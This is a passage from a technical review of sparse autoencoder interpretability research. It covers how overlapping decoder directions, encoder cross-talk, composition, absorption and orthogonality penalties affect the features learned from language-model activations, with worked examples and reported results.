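Both sides give the same reconstruction, and both latents fire on the same inputs. With orthogonal atoms and λ = 0.5, the cosine between parent and child changes from 0 to −0.45, and the cosine between two children changes from 0 to 0.2. The TopK loss is the same for both versions, but an L1 penalty is lower at λ = 0 because the activations are smaller.

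The days of the week are a difficult case for the theory because it assumes that small sets of atomic directions are always well-conditioned, which rules out even three atoms in one plane. Peng and colleagues suggest that correlated activations can produce a ring without any overlap between directions. For instance, if the seven days have orthogonal directions, and each day's token activates its own direction at 1 and those of the days before and after it at 0.5, then the first two principal components contain 81% of the variance and show a regular ring in weekly order. A ring in a two-dimensional plot therefore does not prove that the feature is two-dimensional.

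### Duplication or sampling

A tight cluster of latents may be redundant, with several latents representing what one or two could. It may also represent a feature that varies along a curve or within a subspace, with each latent covering one region. Comparing the latents' firing patterns is a first way to distinguish these cases. Duplicates should respond to the same values of the feature or divide them arbitrarily. Latents that sample a circle should respond to neighbouring values, and the cosines between them should fall with distance around the circle.

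Changing the dictionary size also helps distinguish the readings. If an SAE samples a continuous circle with one active latent at a time, doubling the latents from 14 to 28 raises the cosine between neighbours from 0.90 to 0.97. If the latents are molecules, they should instead move towards orthogonality once the SAE has enough latents and enough of them can be active. The first-letter latents did move towards orthogonality, but first letters do not vary continuously, so they are a poor test of the circle. Repeating the comparison with months or colours would be more informative, especially if researchers varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents separately.

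Retraining the SAE also helps identify these groups. An SAE that samples a circle can place its latents at different points in each run, so cosines between individual latents across runs would be lower, while the principal angles between the subspaces they span would stay near zero. Consistent with this, the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied spanned similar subspaces from run to run.

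One can also replace the group's contribution with its projection onto a few dimensions and check how much the model's predictions change. If they change little, the extra latents were unnecessary for reconstruction, although separate labels for Monday and Tuesday may still be useful to a reader.

Latents can share a low-dimensional subspace and still have separate roles. In one GPT-2 dictionary, Cho and colleagues found 364 latents that each respond to a single word, nearly all at layer 0. Their average cosine was 0.10, compared with 0.02 for the other latents. By one estimate the group had about half the dimension of the rest, but its members were almost never active together. Across several models and SAEs, deleting such a latent significantly lowered its word's score in 178 of 208 layers, so most of these latents have an effect of their own. In one family of SAEs, however, the word recovered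 to within twice its original rank at least 96% of the time, so the rest of the model could largely compensate for the loss.

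## When overlapping features interact

Because the single-word latents in GPT-2 are almost never active together, their overlap rarely affects a reconstruction. An overlap matters more the more often the two latents fire on the same input, and the more strongly. Both influences enter the energy of the reconstruction, which is its squared length. With decoder directions of unit length,

‖x̂‖² = Σᵢ zᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ (dᵢᵀdⱼ) zᵢzⱼ

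The first sum has one term per latent, and the second contains the cross terms. In the plane example, with activations of 2 and 1, the two sums were 5 and 3.2.

### Effective interference

Costa and Tolooshams average each pair's contribution over the data and call the result effective interference:

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢᵀdⱼ) E[zᵢzⱼ] = cᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × mᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the overlap, πᵢⱼ is the co-activation frequency (the share of inputs on which both latents are active) and mᵢⱼ is the mean of zᵢzⱼ on those inputs. The pair adds 2Iᵢⱼ to the average energy.

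Suppose two latents have a cosine of 0.6 but are never active on the same input. Their co-activation rate π is 0, so their effective interference is also 0. Another two latents have a cosine of only 0.1, but they are active together on 5% of inputs, where the mean product of their activations is 4. Their effective interference is 0.1 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.02. Ranking by cosine would put the first pair far ahead, although its overlap never changes the length of a reconstruction. With the same cosine of 0.1, co-activation on 0.5% of inputs and a mean product of 40 would also give 0.02, so Costa and Tolooshams keep the three factors alongside the effective interference.

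A co-activation frequency of 5% is very high. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and 40 active on each input, the average pair is active together on about 6 inputs in a million. Every input still has 780 active pairs, so the cross terms can have a large sum.

Effective interference is proportional to overlap only if E[zᵢzⱼ] is the same for every pair. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that it varies a great deal. The paper's SAEs describe embeddings of scientific abstracts, 272,000 from astronomy and 153,000 from computer science. It uses co-activation counts to group latents into families with one general parent and several more specific children. In astronomy, parents and children were typically active together 7 to 12 times as often as two children were. In computer science, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. The method itself produces some of the difference between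 parent-child and child-child pairs, because it links latents by their strongest co-activations. Still, two astronomy children with similar decoder directions could have little effective interference, while a parent and child with the same overlap would have much more.

Lengthening a decoder direction and shrinking its activations by the same factor leaves effective interference unchanged. Effective interference does depend on the metric, because a metric M replaces the inner product dᵢᵀdⱼ with dᵢᵀMdⱼ. If M = JᵀJ for a constant Jacobian J, this new inner product is the numerator of causal similarity.

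### Decoder overlap and encoder cross-talk

Effective interference uses the decoder overlaps in DᵀD, while cross-talk depends on WᵀD, and the two tables can differ completely. Take the three directions in the plane again, with the encoder vectors w₁ = (1, −4/3) and w₂ = (0, 5/3) for the first two latents:

| | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with d₁ | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Overlap with d₂ | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
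| Effect on latent 1's score | 1 | 0 | −1.67 |
| Effect on latent 2's score | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |

Latents 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.8 but no cross-talk. The directions d₂ and d₃ are orthogonal, but one unit of d₃ still raises latent 2's score by 1.33.

These encoder vectors are the least-squares readouts when only latents 1 and 2 are active. If only latents 1 and 3 are active, the least-squares readout for latent 1 is (1, 3/4) instead, so its single encoder vector can't be optimal for both pairs.

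The best compromise depends on how the latents are used. If w₁ = (1, t), we can choose t to minimise a weighted sum of the squared cross-talk from d₂ and d₃. With equal weights, the best t is 0, which gives the tied encoder d₁. If d₂ has nine times the weight of d₃, the best t is about −0.99. Cross-talk from d₂ then falls from 0.8 to 0.21, while cross-talk from d₃ grows from −0.6 to −1.39. An encoder can therefore reduce cross-talk from a feature that often co-occurs with its own by accepting more from one that rarely does.

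Trained encoders seem to vary in how closely they align with their decoders. Neel Nanda's SAE for a one-layer model had a median encoder–decoder cosine of 0.5, while *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder and decoder vectors of SAEs for Gemma 2 as highly aligned. These findings don't determine the amount of cross-talk, which depends on the encoder vector of one latent and the decoder direction of another. For example, the encoder vectors (1, −4/3) and (1, 4/3) both have a cosine of 0.6 with d₁, but the cross-talk from d₂ is 0 for the first and 1.6 for the second.

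Liu and Deng also show that a latent can look different depending on whether one examines its encoder or its decoder. They compared each encoder vector with the model's input-token vectors, and each decoder direction with its output-token vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, encoder vectors that matched a coherent group of tokens were common in the first layers and nearly absent after the first third of the network. The share of decoder directions that matched such a group rose from almost none to more than half in the last layer. Llama-3.1-8B has separate vectors for input and output tokens, which may account for much of this difference. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for both, the two comparisons gave similar results.

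### Four ways to accommodate overlap

Costa and Tolooshams derive a balance that holds for every active latent. Write the activation as x = Dz + r, where r is the reconstruction error, and substitute it into zᵢ = wᵢᵀx + bᵢ. Rearranging gives

0 = (wᵢᵀdᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢᵀdⱼ)zⱼ + bᵢ + wᵢᵀr

The terms are the mismatch in the latent's response to its own direction, the incoming cross-talk, the bias, and the encoder's response to the error r. If the codes are the least-squares solution for the active latents, r is orthogonal to every active decoder direction, so the last term is zero for a tied encoder, though not necessarily for a separate one.

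With a tied encoder of unit length and no bias, only the cross-talk is left, and the balance for the whole support becomes

(D_SᵀD_S − I)z_S = 0

On a single input, cross-talk from several latents might happen to cancel. But if the codes on this support vary in every direction, the equation holds only if D_SᵀD_S = I, so latents that are active together must be orthogonal. Latents that are never active on the same input can overlap.

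Gradient descent pushes the same way. For two active latents, a step of size η changes their overlap from c to approximately

c − 2ηc‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖²

For example, let x = 2d₁ + d₂ in the plane, where d₁ and d₂ are unit vectors with an overlap of 0.8. Because of cross-talk, the tied scores are 2.8 and 2.6 instead of 2 and 1. A step with η = 0.01 lowers the overlap to about 0.75. With directions shorter than unit length, tied latents can keep or even increase a positive overlap, because the two contributions no longer overshoot the input.

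A learned bias can cancel the average cross-talk without any change in the directions:

bᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ cᵢⱼ E[zⱼ | i active]

It is a single number, so it cannot cancel the cross-talk separately on each input.

Another option is to scale the encoder vector, wᵢ = αᵢdᵢ, without a bias. Balancing the averages gives the gain

αᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cᵢⱼ E[zⱼ | i active] / E[zᵢ | i active])

The gain should be below 1 when cross-talk is positive on average and above 1 when it is negative on average, as long as the denominator is positive.

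Finally, an SAE can learn encoder directions that are separate from the decoder's. The targets are then

wᵢᵀdᵢ = 1 and wᵢᵀdⱼ = 0 for co-active j ≠ i

This is the only case in which two latents can overlap heavily while the encoder computes both activations correctly on every input. Even then, it is possible only if each latent has a single encoder vector that works for every set of active latents that includes it.

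Suppose latent 1 should have activation 2 whenever it is active, and that latent 2 has activation 0 in half of those cases and 1 in the other half. If the two latents overlap by 0.8, the cross-talk from latent 2 is 0 or 0.8, which averages 0.4.

| Encoder for latent 1 | Score if latent 2 is at 0 | Score if latent 2 is at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 2 | 2.8 |
| Tied, bias −0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Tied, gain 0.83 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
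| Separate, (1, −4/3) | 2 | 2 |

The bias and the gain are right on average and wrong on both kinds of input. A real SAE can combine all four mechanisms.

### Experiments on Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on the residual stream after layer 8 of Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents on 200 million tokens, with 40 to 46 latents active per input. For each type they compared five encoders and held the rest of the training fixed. The share of variance that the reconstructions left unexplained was:

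| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.100 |
| Tied, with bias | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.091 | 0.086 |
| Tied, with gain | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Tied, with both | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Separate | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

A bias alone brings most of the improvement. Separate encoder directions mainly change how the latents overlap. They add very little to reconstruction and leave more latents unused (18% for JumpReLU, compared with less than 1% for any tied version).

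In the constrained SAEs, the average squared overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training, while the squared effective interference peaked and then fell. The average overlap had almost no room to fall, because the decoder starts from random directions, whose average squared overlap in this space is only about 5% above the Welch minimum. The drop in effective interference is more informative because it means training reduced the overlaps the codes were using. These curves are averages over three runs, which learned quite different dictionaries but had similar curves. All the other results come from one run per setting.

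The distribution of overlaps also fits the theory. In tied SAEs without a bias or gain, the pairs with the largest average product E[zᵢzⱼ] had overlaps near zero or slightly negative. With a bias, a gain or a separate encoder, some of these pairs had clearly positive overlaps. In the SAEs with separate encoders, cross-talk within the positively overlapping pairs was still close to zero.

The learned biases and gains were close to the values the formulas predict, especially for TopK and BatchTopK. For the biases, the average discrepancy was 0.04 to 0.05 in those two types and 0.11 to 0.14 in Matryoshka and JumpReLU. Since the balance is an identity, any discrepancy must come from the response to the reconstruction error. The close match therefore shows that the codes are nearly least-squares optimal. It is weaker evidence that overlap caused training to produce those biases.

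With separate encoders, the absolute values of the cross terms added up to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction energy in all four types. Positive and negative terms partly cancelled, leaving a net contribution of about 15–25%. For example, if the absolute total were 45% and the net contribution 20%, positive terms would add 32.5% and negative terms would subtract 12.5%.

The larger figure, 40–50%, could arise without any structure in the directions. Random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.029, so the cross terms of 40 equally active latents would add up to about 112% of the energy in absolute value. Uneven activations lower this total, and a code as concentrated as 17 equally active latents would give 46%. The net contribution is better evidence of structure, because random positive and negative overlaps would nearly cancel over many inputs. However, with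 the same 17 latents, an average cosine of only 0.016 is enough for a net contribution of 20%. A component shared by all the directions could produce that average, so the result may also depend on the fixed vector that Costa and Tolooshams subtract from the activations first.

The pattern was similar in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Public SAEs with separate encoders for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B generally showed even higher effective interference. When Costa and Tolooshams raised the number of active latents in TopK SAEs, pairs were active together more often but their products were smaller, and the net contribution followed no single trend.

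### What the sign means

Costa and Tolooshams call positive effective interference constructive and negative effective interference destructive. They stress that these words describe the length of the reconstruction and do not show benefit or harm. The reconstruction error is

E‖x̂ − x‖² = E‖x̂‖² − 2E[xᵀx̂] + E‖x‖²

so a longer reconstruction can be better or worse, depending on how well it lines up with x. With x = 2d₁ + d₂ in the plane, the code (2, 1) has a positive cross term of 3.2 and no error. The tied code (2.8, 2.6) has a positive cross term of 11.6 and a squared error of 5.2.

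Effective interference also depends on how an SAE splits features. Splitting one latent into two identical copies, each with half the activation, leaves the reconstruction unchanged but moves half of the latent's energy into a cross term. Comparing total effective interference between two dictionaries can therefore mislead if one splits features more than the other.

The theory treats the support as fixed, and its result about gradient steps covers only two active latents and a small step that leaves both active. Costa and Tolooshams do not claim that effective interference measures interpretability or effects on the model's behaviour.

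### Interaction inside the network

In a standard SAE, the contributions zᵢdᵢ and zⱼdⱼ simply add. A cross term appears in the squared length, but neither latent changes what the other adds to x̂. Whether two features interact in the language model depends on the layers that read them. Let F be some output of those layers, such as a logit, and compare four runs:

F(both) − F(without i) − F(without j) + F(without either)

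If the later layers were linear, this difference would be zero regardless of overlap. With a nonlinearity, it can be large even for orthogonal directions. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1.5), where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two orthogonal latents. The output is 0.5 when both activations are 1, and 0 when either latent is removed. The interaction is therefore 0.5, even though the effective interference is 0.

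Attention offers another route, since it lets a feature at one token affect how the model uses a feature at another. Leaving aside normalisation and position, the score between latent i in the query and latent j in the key is

dᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K dⱼ / √d_head

where d_head is the number of dimensions in the head. This is yet another table of products between decoder directions. It is not symmetric, and the Euclidean overlap does not determine it.

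Liu and Deng used such scores to find latents that should steer attention in the next layer of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Some, the query latents, concentrated their attention on a few keys. Others, the key latents, attracted strong attention from several queries. Across tests, removing a query latent changed the attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable latent. For key latents, the range was 9 to 37 times. These experiments confirm that the latents matter to attention, but because they removed one latent at a time, they don't test the predicted score for any particular pair.

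### When decoder cosines miss a transition

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* looks for three-way relations in Pythia-160M. It uses one SAE for the residual stream after layer 7, another for the output of layer 8's feed-forward part, and a third for the residual stream after layer 8. Their latents are called state, update and target latents here. A triple scores highly if the state s and update u together predict the activation t of the target better than their separate effects would suggest:

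(E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / std(t)

The researchers ran 20 million tokens through the model and kept 262,735 triples. On tokens where both the state and the update were active, they removed the update latent's contribution and re-encoded the residual stream. They counted an effect as strong if the target's activation changed by an average of at least two of its standard deviations. Of the triples, 38,125 (14.5%) showed a strong effect.

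A high cosine between decoder directions is a good sign of a direct effect, but most strong effects occur without one. When the update and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% of the triples were strong, compared with about 14% of the rest. In 88.0% of the strong triples, the target's decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with both the state's and the update's, so a search using that threshold would have missed them. With a threshold of 0.4, it would still have missed 62.1%.

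The results for Gemma-3-4B were weaker. The researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-scoring triples between layers 21 and 22 and found 12,139 strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of them and below 0.4 in 18.9%. Ranking triples by the cosine between update and target recovered 68.2% of the strong effects, while ranking by the cosine between state and target recovered 13.8%. The researchers call all of these results preliminary.

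Part of the explanation may be cross-talk. In Pythia-160M, the feed-forward layer adds its output directly to the residual stream, so removing an update latent with activation zᵤ and direction dᵤ changes the target's encoder score by exactly −zᵤ(wₜᵀdᵤ). Under TopK, the target stays active only if its new score is still among the k highest. The change in score depends on the target's encoder vector wₜ, but the decoder cosine compares dᵤ with the target's decoder direction dₜ. The product wₜᵀdᵤ would be a fairer geometric baseline, and it also needs only the SAEs' weights.

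The threshold for a strong effect can also be low when the target rarely activates. Suppose a target has activation 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.032, so a 6% drop in its activation counts as strong.

Removing the update also doesn't show whether the state is needed. A smaller experiment tests this more directly by removing state latents before layer 8 and measuring the update latents. Among the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% showed a strong effect. In this experiment, the change passes through the layer's own computation, so the result is evidence that features in the residual stream influence what the feed-forward part writes. The percentage applies only to the highest-ranked pairs, not to pairs in general.

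### Combinations that are not sums

The two features might also combine before the SAE reads the activation. If a language model represents "Starbucks" by something other than a sum of directions for stars and coffee, a standard SAE needs a separate latent for it. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but add products of activations to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖgᵢⱼₖ

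The vector aᵢ is the ordinary decoder direction for a single latent, while bᵢⱼ and gᵢⱼₖ are directions for pairs and triples of latents and can point outside the span of the aᵢ. With these extra directions, a latent's effect on the reconstruction depends on which other latents are active, so a Gram matrix of the aᵢ doesn't fully describe the decoder.

With 16,384 latents, there are too many pairs to store a vector for each. Koromilas and colleagues instead project the code onto a small set of shared directions, multiply the results and map them back to activation space. For GPT-2, this increases the number of parameters by about 3%.

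They measured the strength of each pair's product term in GPT-2 and compared it with how often the two latents were active together. The correlation was 0.06. In an ordinary SAE, the covariance of activations had a correlation of 0.82 with co-activation. They conclude that the product terms capture composition and not just co-occurrence. The difference is partly due to how the two measures are computed, because covariance uses joint activations and the strength of a product term uses only the decoder's weights. The overlaps of an ordinary decoder, which also come from weights, would be a better comparison. A low correlation also doesn't show what the terms represent.

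Koromilas and colleagues tested how well a single latent could classify texts, for example by language or topic. Across four language models and three types of SAE, the products raised the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) by about 8 points. The gain ranged from 0.7 points for a TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B to 12.3 points for BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. When the classifier could use five latents, the average gain fell to about 5.5 points, and for the TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B the ordinary SAE scored higher, 84.6 to 77.6. Much of the information was therefore present in the ordinary SAEs, but spread over more latents.

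It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the products and how much from the new way of building the decoder. In an ablation on GPT-2, requiring the shared directions to be orthonormal raised the score from 75.0 to 77.9, but all three versions tested contained products, so the ablation cannot separate the two effects.

The reconstruction results give little support to the idea that the activations contain such products. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero makes the model an ordinary SAE, so with optimal training it should reconstruct at least as well as one. Its squared error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in 7 of the 12 comparisons, lower in 3 and the same in 2. The differences were mostly small and may reflect imperfect training, but one would expect a clear improvement if products of features made up a large part of the activations.

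Some of the learned pairs look meaningful. One combines latents for stars and coffee in text about Starbucks, and another combines surgery with transgender topics in text about gender reassignment. To estimate how common this is, Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score 70,000 pairs for how well the product matched the concept that the two latents suggest together. About 12% scored above 0.9. Without scores for random pairs, it is hard to know how many of these matches a language model would report for any set of pairs.

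The PolySAE paper also tested whether adding the directions of two latents to GPT-2's activations made the combined concept more likely. Adding the directions for Canada and oil, for instance, made the model name the Keystone XL pipeline, while the same method with an ordinary SAE gave Trans Mountain. Over 324 prompts for 27 concepts, the PolySAE directions improved the target word's rank in 230 cases and worsened it in 3. They did better than the ordinary SAE's directions for 21 of the 27 concepts, although the concepts came from examples that PolySAE had found. The added vector was aᵢ + aⱼ, without the product term bᵢⱼ, so the experiment shows that PolySAE learns useful single directions. Adding bᵢⱼ by itself would test more directly whether the language model uses the combination.

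## Overlap as a training penalty and a warning sign

PolySAE has extra decoder directions for combinations that are not sums. An ordinary SAE can also use a single latent for a combination that is only a sum, because one active latent is sparser than two. The decoder direction of such a latent has a high cosine with those of all its components. Several researchers have therefore added a penalty on overlap to the training loss. Overlap can also be a warning that another training setting is wrong, such as the number of latents active on each input.

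### Composition and absorption

*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) illustrates the problem with an SAE with three latents for three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. Suppose the features have orthogonal unit directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ and always occur at strength 1. If the third latent has the direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 instead of f₃, it can reconstruct f₁ + f₂ by itself with an activation of 1.41, while separate latents for f₁ and f₂ would need a total activation of 2.

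The combined latent leaves no latent to represent feature 3. Under the L1 loss with λ = 0.2 and the best possible codes, the combined latent lowers the loss by 0.107 whenever features 1 and 2 occur together and raises it by 0.81 whenever feature 3 occurs. It therefore lowers the average loss if the pair is more than about 7.6 times as common as feature 3. Researchers call this composition.

A wider dictionary has room for feature 3, but also for more combinations. If features 1 and 2 occur in varying proportions, the SAE can add latents for 2f₁ + f₂ and f₁ + 2f₂, which have a cosine of 0.8. Till suspects this explains much of the feature splitting Bricken and colleagues saw, such as separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. If each latent were an equal mix of a direction for "the" and an orthogonal direction for its subject, their cosine would be 0.5.

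In absorption, a general latent doesn't fire on inputs where a more specific one does. A latent for words that start with E, for example, might fire on every such word except "elephant". Since "elephant" always starts with E, the elephant latent can use the decoder direction (f_E + f_elephant)/√2 and reconstruct both features by itself, which again lowers the total activation. Unlike composition, this doesn't take a latent away from another feature, and the reconstruction is just as good on every input. The decoder directions of the two latents then have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

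*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports this pattern in toy models with known features. The specific latent's decoder direction took on part of the general feature, and the general latent's encoder vector gained a negative component along the specific feature. When the features varied in strength, the general latent sometimes still fired, but very weakly. TopK SAEs also showed signs of this partial absorption, so it does not require an L1 penalty.

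### Penalising the nearest neighbour

Till proposed adding the absolute cosines between all pairs of feature directions to the loss. In the three-latent example, these cosines add up to 1.41 with the combined latent and to 0 without it. The penalty has to act on the decoder, because the combined latent's encoder vector can be orthogonal to those of its parts even though their decoder directions overlap. A reader of the post showed that the encoder vectors (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), with a suitable bias, can detect "only feature 1", "only feature 2" and "both".

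Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, turned the idea into a practical method. They add γ times the following penalty to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE:

average over latents i of (maxⱼ≠ᵢ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

The penalty squares each latent's largest cosine with any other latent, so a cosine of 0.7 adds 49 times as much as one of 0.1. The cosines are signed, so a pair of opposite directions adds no penalty, which suits nonnegative activations.

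At each training step, OrtSAE randomly divides its 65,536 latents into 8 chunks of 8,192 and searches for neighbours only within each chunk. This reduces the number of pairs to compare to 268 million. Two near-copies land in the same chunk about once every eight steps. Because the chunk size is fixed, the computation grows in proportion to the number of latents instead of its square.

Computing the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well. Training then took 361 minutes, compared with 325 for BatchTopK. With 64 chunks it took 340 minutes, but the average nearest-neighbour cosine was about 0.20, up from 0.10 with four chunks. Korznikov and colleagues put the training overhead of Matryoshka SAEs, the main competing method, at 50%, but it was 15% in their own timings.

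They trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. With 70 active latents per input, the results for layer 20 of Gemma were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| Average nearest-neighbour cosine | 0.354 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| Composition | 0.490 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| Absorption | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.308 | 0.385 | 0.322 |

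OrtSAE's nearest-neighbour cosine is close to the 0.09 expected for random directions, and OrtSAE loses little reconstruction quality. Korznikov and colleagues report that it has 65% less absorption and 15% less composition than BatchTopK at layer 12. A 65% reduction implies an absorption rate of about 0.09, but they report rates of 0.15 to 0.20 when comparing chunk sizes in the same setting.

The absorption results are the most informative, because absorption depends on when latents fire and the penalty acts only on decoder directions. But a lower cosine did not always mean less absorption. Matryoshka had higher cosines than OrtSAE but about one-sixth of its absorption, and the order was the same in Llama. Matryoshka's smaller nested dictionaries have to reconstruct the activations on their own, so training favors general latents that keep firing. This seems to address absorption more directly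 than pushing decoder directions apart.

The composition score is closer to the penalty. It is the variance explained when a second SAE decomposes the decoder directions, as in Leask and colleagues' experiment. The second SAE has a quarter as many latents as the first, so it could copy a quarter of the directions exactly, and even unrelated directions should score about 0.25. OrtSAE's score of 0.340 is not far above that. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a rival penalty based on consistency across samples, measures composition by the average maximum cosine, which is nearly the same quantity that OrtSAE minimises. Its SAEs marginally outperform OrtSAE on that measure, but a random dictionary would also do very well.

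The claim about distinct features has a similar weakness. Korznikov and colleagues say that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features, but the 9% is the share of OrtSAE latents whose cosine with every BatchTopK latent is below 0.2. The corresponding share of BatchTopK latents is 1.5%. A latent pointing in a random direction would also fall below this threshold. The new latents could be features that BatchTopK missed, or the penalty could have pushed them into directions that match no feature. Automatic descriptions were about as accurate for OrtSAE as for the other SAEs, but the test sampled latents from the whole dictionary, so it is weak evidence about these 9%.

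Some decompositions look sensible. One BatchTopK latent fired only on "Queen", and its direction was approximately the sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for the token "Queen" and one for royal titles. Another, for "jaw", split into latents for the token itself, for mouths and for the token "aw". The researchers selected cases in which the sum had a cosine above 0.95 with the original direction, so the examples don't show how many latents split this way.

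OrtSAE's gains on downstream tasks were modest. It was better than BatchTopK but worse than Matryoshka at removing spurious correlations, for instance stopping a profession classifier from relying on gender. All three were about equal at detecting a concept from a few latents and at changing one attribute of a city without changing others.

### Penalising every pair

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalise the squares of all off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix, so the penalty also applies to pairs of latents with opposite directions. To save computation, they draw 1,024 of 65,536 latents at each step, so any particular pair is drawn only about once in 4,100 steps.

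They aim to change one concept in a model without disturbing the rest. They prove an upper bound on the gap between the intended and actual effect of such a change, and the bound shrinks as the average squared overlap falls. The proof assumes that the model reads each feature by taking the inner product of the feature's decoder direction with the activation, as a tied encoder does, so it doesn't cover models with separate readouts.

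Miller and colleagues first fine-tuned an SAE for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B under the penalty. They then froze its decoder, inserted the SAE into the model and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. They took 12 latents for men's first names and, for each of the 132 ordered pairs, switched off one latent and added the other's direction on 30 problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without one. Accuracy on the mathematics did not change significantly. When they replaced a latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem.

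The success rate rose with each increase in the penalty, which supports their account. Side effects did not change as steadily. By one measure, the share of the original answer's tokens that reappeared in the same order after the swap, the results were 0.763 without a penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, and 0.773 with the strongest. Each penalty also had its own SAE, name latents and fine-tuned model, so the angles were not the only difference.

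These results suggest that a language model can learn to work with a dictionary whose features overlap less, and that swapping concepts is then more reliable. They do not show that the features of the original Gemma-2-2B were nearly orthogonal, because fine-tuning adapted the model to the dictionary.

### Too few active latents

The number of latents active per input can itself cause overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that an SAE limited to too few active latents mixes features that occur together. Consider two orthogonal features of strength 1 and an SAE that can use one latent per input, with tied weights and no bias. Keep latent 2 at f₂ and tilt latent 1 away from f₁ towards f₂ by an angle θ. If a share p of inputs contains only feature 1 and a share q contains both, the average squared error is

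p sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0 the slope of the error is −2q, so a small tilt lowers the error if the features ever occur together. The error is smallest when tan 2θ = 2q/p. If q is a tenth of p, the best tilt is 5.7° and the two latents' overlap is 0.10. If q equals p, the best tilt is 32° and the overlap is 0.53. The tilted latent no longer represents feature 1 correctly, but it partly makes up for the missing second latent.

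Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested this on five orthogonal features, with two active on average. One feature, f₀, was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of 2 active latents learned all five directions. With an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each gained a component of f₀, even though training had started from the correct solution. The component was negative if f₀ was negatively correlated with the other features. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly gain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

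Uncorrelated features did not mix in this experiment, although the formula predicts mixing for any two features that sometimes occur together. The formula leaves out biases, which may explain the difference.

A larger toy model had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with 5 active latents learned the wrong dictionary but had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the dictionary of true features under the same limit. Till suggested testing overlap penalties by checking reconstruction, which should become substantially worse if orthogonality is a poor assumption. This result undermines that test, because reconstruction could also become worse when the penalty moves the directions closer to the true features.

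With too many active latents, the SAE also mixed features, but it still learned many of them correctly. Lowering the number of active latents from 20 to 11 during training produced the correct dictionary, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not, probably because the mixed directions were already a local optimum.

In a real language model the true features are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest comparing SAEs by the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Mixing should raise this average because many latents share components. In the toy model, the average was lowest at 11 active latents, the right number. It was also lowest at or near the right number when the true features overlapped slightly, and when the SAE had half as many latents as there were features.

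The results for language models were less clear. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average cosine had a distinct minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range but rose sharply when few latents were active. In both models this rise began just below about 200 active latents, and detecting concepts from a few latents worked best at around 200. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out numbers of active latents that are clearly too low, and advise using it alongside other tests where possible.

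Average cosine is useful for detecting mixing spread across many latents, but nearest-neighbour cosine is better for detecting duplicates. If every latent in a dictionary of 32,768 had one exact copy, the copies would add only about 0.00003 to the average over all pairs, while every nearest-neighbour cosine would be 1. The average is also much less useful as a diagnostic if the training loss penalises overlap, because the penalty can lower the average without correcting the number of active latents.

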